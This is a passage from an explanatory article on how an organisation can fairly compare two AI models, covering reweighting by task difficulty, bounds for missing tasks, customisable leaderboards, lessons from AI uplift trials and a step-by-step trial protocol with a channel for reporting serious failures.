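Each hard task now counts five times as much as a routine one, and B correctly ranks as the better choice. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it after failing to produce usable variants of some prompts. It sorted the original prompts into ten groups by difficulty and weighted each group by its share of the original set.

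The correction makes the result less precise, because half the weight now rests on ten tasks. If the firm wants to apply the result to future months with the same mix, the standard error is

√(0.5² × 0.55 × 0.45/50 + 0.5² × 0.35 × 0.65/10) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 29% to 61%, so the firm can't be confident that B is better. The ten hard tasks account for about four-fifths of the variance. With 30 tasks of each type, the firm would have done the same amount of work and had a standard error of about 6 points.

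Reweighting also assumes that the hard tasks staff submitted resemble the ones they kept back. Suppose they submitted only the easier hard tasks, and A won 50% of those. If A would have won 31.25% of the other 40, its true rate on all hard tasks is still 35%. But the firm would calculate

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5%

and choose the wrong model despite the correction. Collecting more tasks in the same way wouldn't help.

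Bounds show how much the result depends on the missing tasks. Suppose again that A won 35% of the ten hard tasks. If a tie counts as half a win, A has 31 wins from the 60 tasks in the trial. It would have won 31% of the month's work if it had lost all 40 missing tasks, and 71% if it had won them all. The firm can narrow this range only by making an assumption, which it should state, as TFD did for METR's missing tasks. For instance, if A would have won between 20% and 50% of the missing tasks, its overall win rate is between 39% and 51%.

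Working out what would reverse the decision may be more useful. A needs 19 more wins to reach 50%, so it would be the better choice only if it won more than 47.5% of the missing tasks. The firm's staff can judge whether that is plausible, given that A won 35% of the hard tasks they submitted.

The best solution is to recover some of the missing tasks. If the firm ran a random 10 of the 40, it could use A's win rate on those 10 to estimate how many of the 40 A would win. The estimate for the month would have a standard error of about 6 points and would be unbiased even if staff had originally submitted only the easiest of the hard tasks.

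### Rankings that users reweight themselves

Publishing results by task type lets readers apply them to their own work. If hard tasks make up a share h of a company's work, model A's win rate there is

55% − 20% × h

with h between 0 and 1. A is therefore the better choice for any company where less than a quarter of the work is hard, and B is better for the rest. The single figure of 45% would be no help to a company whose work is 10% hard, where A would win 53%.

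Jung and colleagues built an experimental version of LMArena's ranking that lets users weight the results by the kinds of prompt that matter to them. Users can choose categories, exclude irrelevant subcategories and give a category double weight, and the ranking changes as they do so. They can also open individual prompts to see what a category contains.

The choice of category affects the ranking much more for some kinds of work than for others. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

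Ten people with AI experience each used the system in a 45-minute session to choose one of ten models for a particular job. One participant, choosing a model to teach mathematics, left out topics too advanced for the intended students. Another saw that a model had won every contest in a category but ignored this because there had been so few contests. A third combined related categories to get a larger sample. These are sensible ways to use the system, but the study didn't test whether participants chose better models than they would have from the ordinary ranking.

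Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A manager could also change the weights until a favourite model came first. To prevent this, an organisation should take the weights from its work log before anyone sees the results. It should also update them, because *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that what people ask models changes considerably over time.

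Weighting tasks differently doesn't correct mistaken votes. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check answers to mathematical questions. When only one of two answers was right, voters had chosen it 74% of the time. Giving mathematics more weight would help a buyer find the model whose mathematical answers people preferred, which isn't always the most accurate one.

### Advice from people who run trials

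Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running AI uplift studies, nearly all of which randomly gave some people access to a language model and withheld it from others. Half of the studies had 110 participants or fewer. The interviews produced a list of nine problems and nine kinds of solution. The table lists each problem with one or more proposed solutions and an assessment of whether the problem would also affect a trial between two models.

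| Problem in uplift studies | Proposed solution | In a trial between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of the real work | Shared libraries of tasks | Remains |
| Studies differ in what people without AI may use | Agreed rules for comparison groups | Mostly disappears, because everyone has AI |
| The right participants are hard to recruit | Studies built into phased product launches | Remains |
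| People differ in their skill with AI | Training, or groups balanced by experience | Remains |
| The model changes during the study | Access to a fixed version | Remains, and either model can change |
| People share methods or use a forbidden tool | Monitoring, separation, or an amnesty for those who admit it | Remains |
| Expectations of AI affect people's work | Assessors who don't know who had AI | Shrinks if the models' names are hidden |
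| Reports omit important details | Restricted access to sensitive information | Remains |
| Results soon go out of date | Fixed versions and clearly stated baselines | Remains |

One practitioner saw a model start refusing more requests after an unannounced update. If this happens during a trial, the organiser may not know that the trial covers two versions of the model.

Phased launches seem especially promising for organisations that deploy AI models. A company that can't give everyone a new model at once could randomly choose which teams get it first, then compare all their work with that of the teams still waiting. Teams don't have to submit tasks for the comparison, so they can't withhold any. However, the company needs records of every team's results and enough teams for the differences between them to average out.

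The practitioners also recommended reweighting results when people drop out, but only to supplement a sound design. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company. Paskov and colleagues didn't test the solutions, so the list is best treated as experienced advice about what can go wrong.

### A protocol for a deploying organisation

An organisation that wants to choose between two models could combine these remedies as follows.

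1. Decide in advance what result would justify a purchase. The firm might buy the more expensive model only if it wins about 60% of the work. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, it needs about 263 votes, or nearly three months' work.
2. Log every task, with its type, expected difficulty and any confidentiality restrictions, before anyone knows which model will handle it.
3. Draw tasks at random within each type and set the weights from the full log. Provide secure access to both models, so that fewer tasks are off limits, and record every refusal with its reason.
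4. Ask the suppliers to keep the models unchanged during the trial, or at least record the version used for each task. Hide the models' names. Give short tasks to both models and show the answers in random order. For long tasks, let chance assign one model.
5. Count every task under the model it was assigned to, including those that staff abandoned or finished with another tool.
6. Ask staff which output they prefer, and have an expert who doesn't know the models' names check a random sample for errors. Keep the two results separate.
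7. Report the result for each type of task before the weighted total. Include the margin of error, bounds for the missing tasks, and the result on those tasks that would reverse the decision. If neither model is clearly better, choose on price, speed or the seriousness of their errors.
8. Run a separate channel for rare, serious failures from the first day of the trial.

The trial can't replace that channel. If a model made no serious errors in 263 tasks, its true error rate could still be about 1.1%, or roughly 14 serious errors a year at a firm with 1,200 tasks a year. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or malicious behaviour rather than average effects, and the same can be true of a hospital's decision to buy a model.

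Staff and affected patients or customers should be able to report a failure on any task, even one outside the sample. A named person should record what happened and which model version was involved, then repeat the request several times on both models. The organisation should also test both models on the errors it fears most, such as a wrong drug dose or a missed legal deadline, and check a random sample of outputs that nobody complained about.

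These reports shouldn't go into the average score, where hundreds of satisfactory emails could outweigh one dangerous prescription. The organisation should agree beforehand which failures would suspend a model immediately, even if it was leading the trial. The reporting channel should stay open after the purchase. The organisation should also run a new trial when there is a new version of the model or a large change in its own work.
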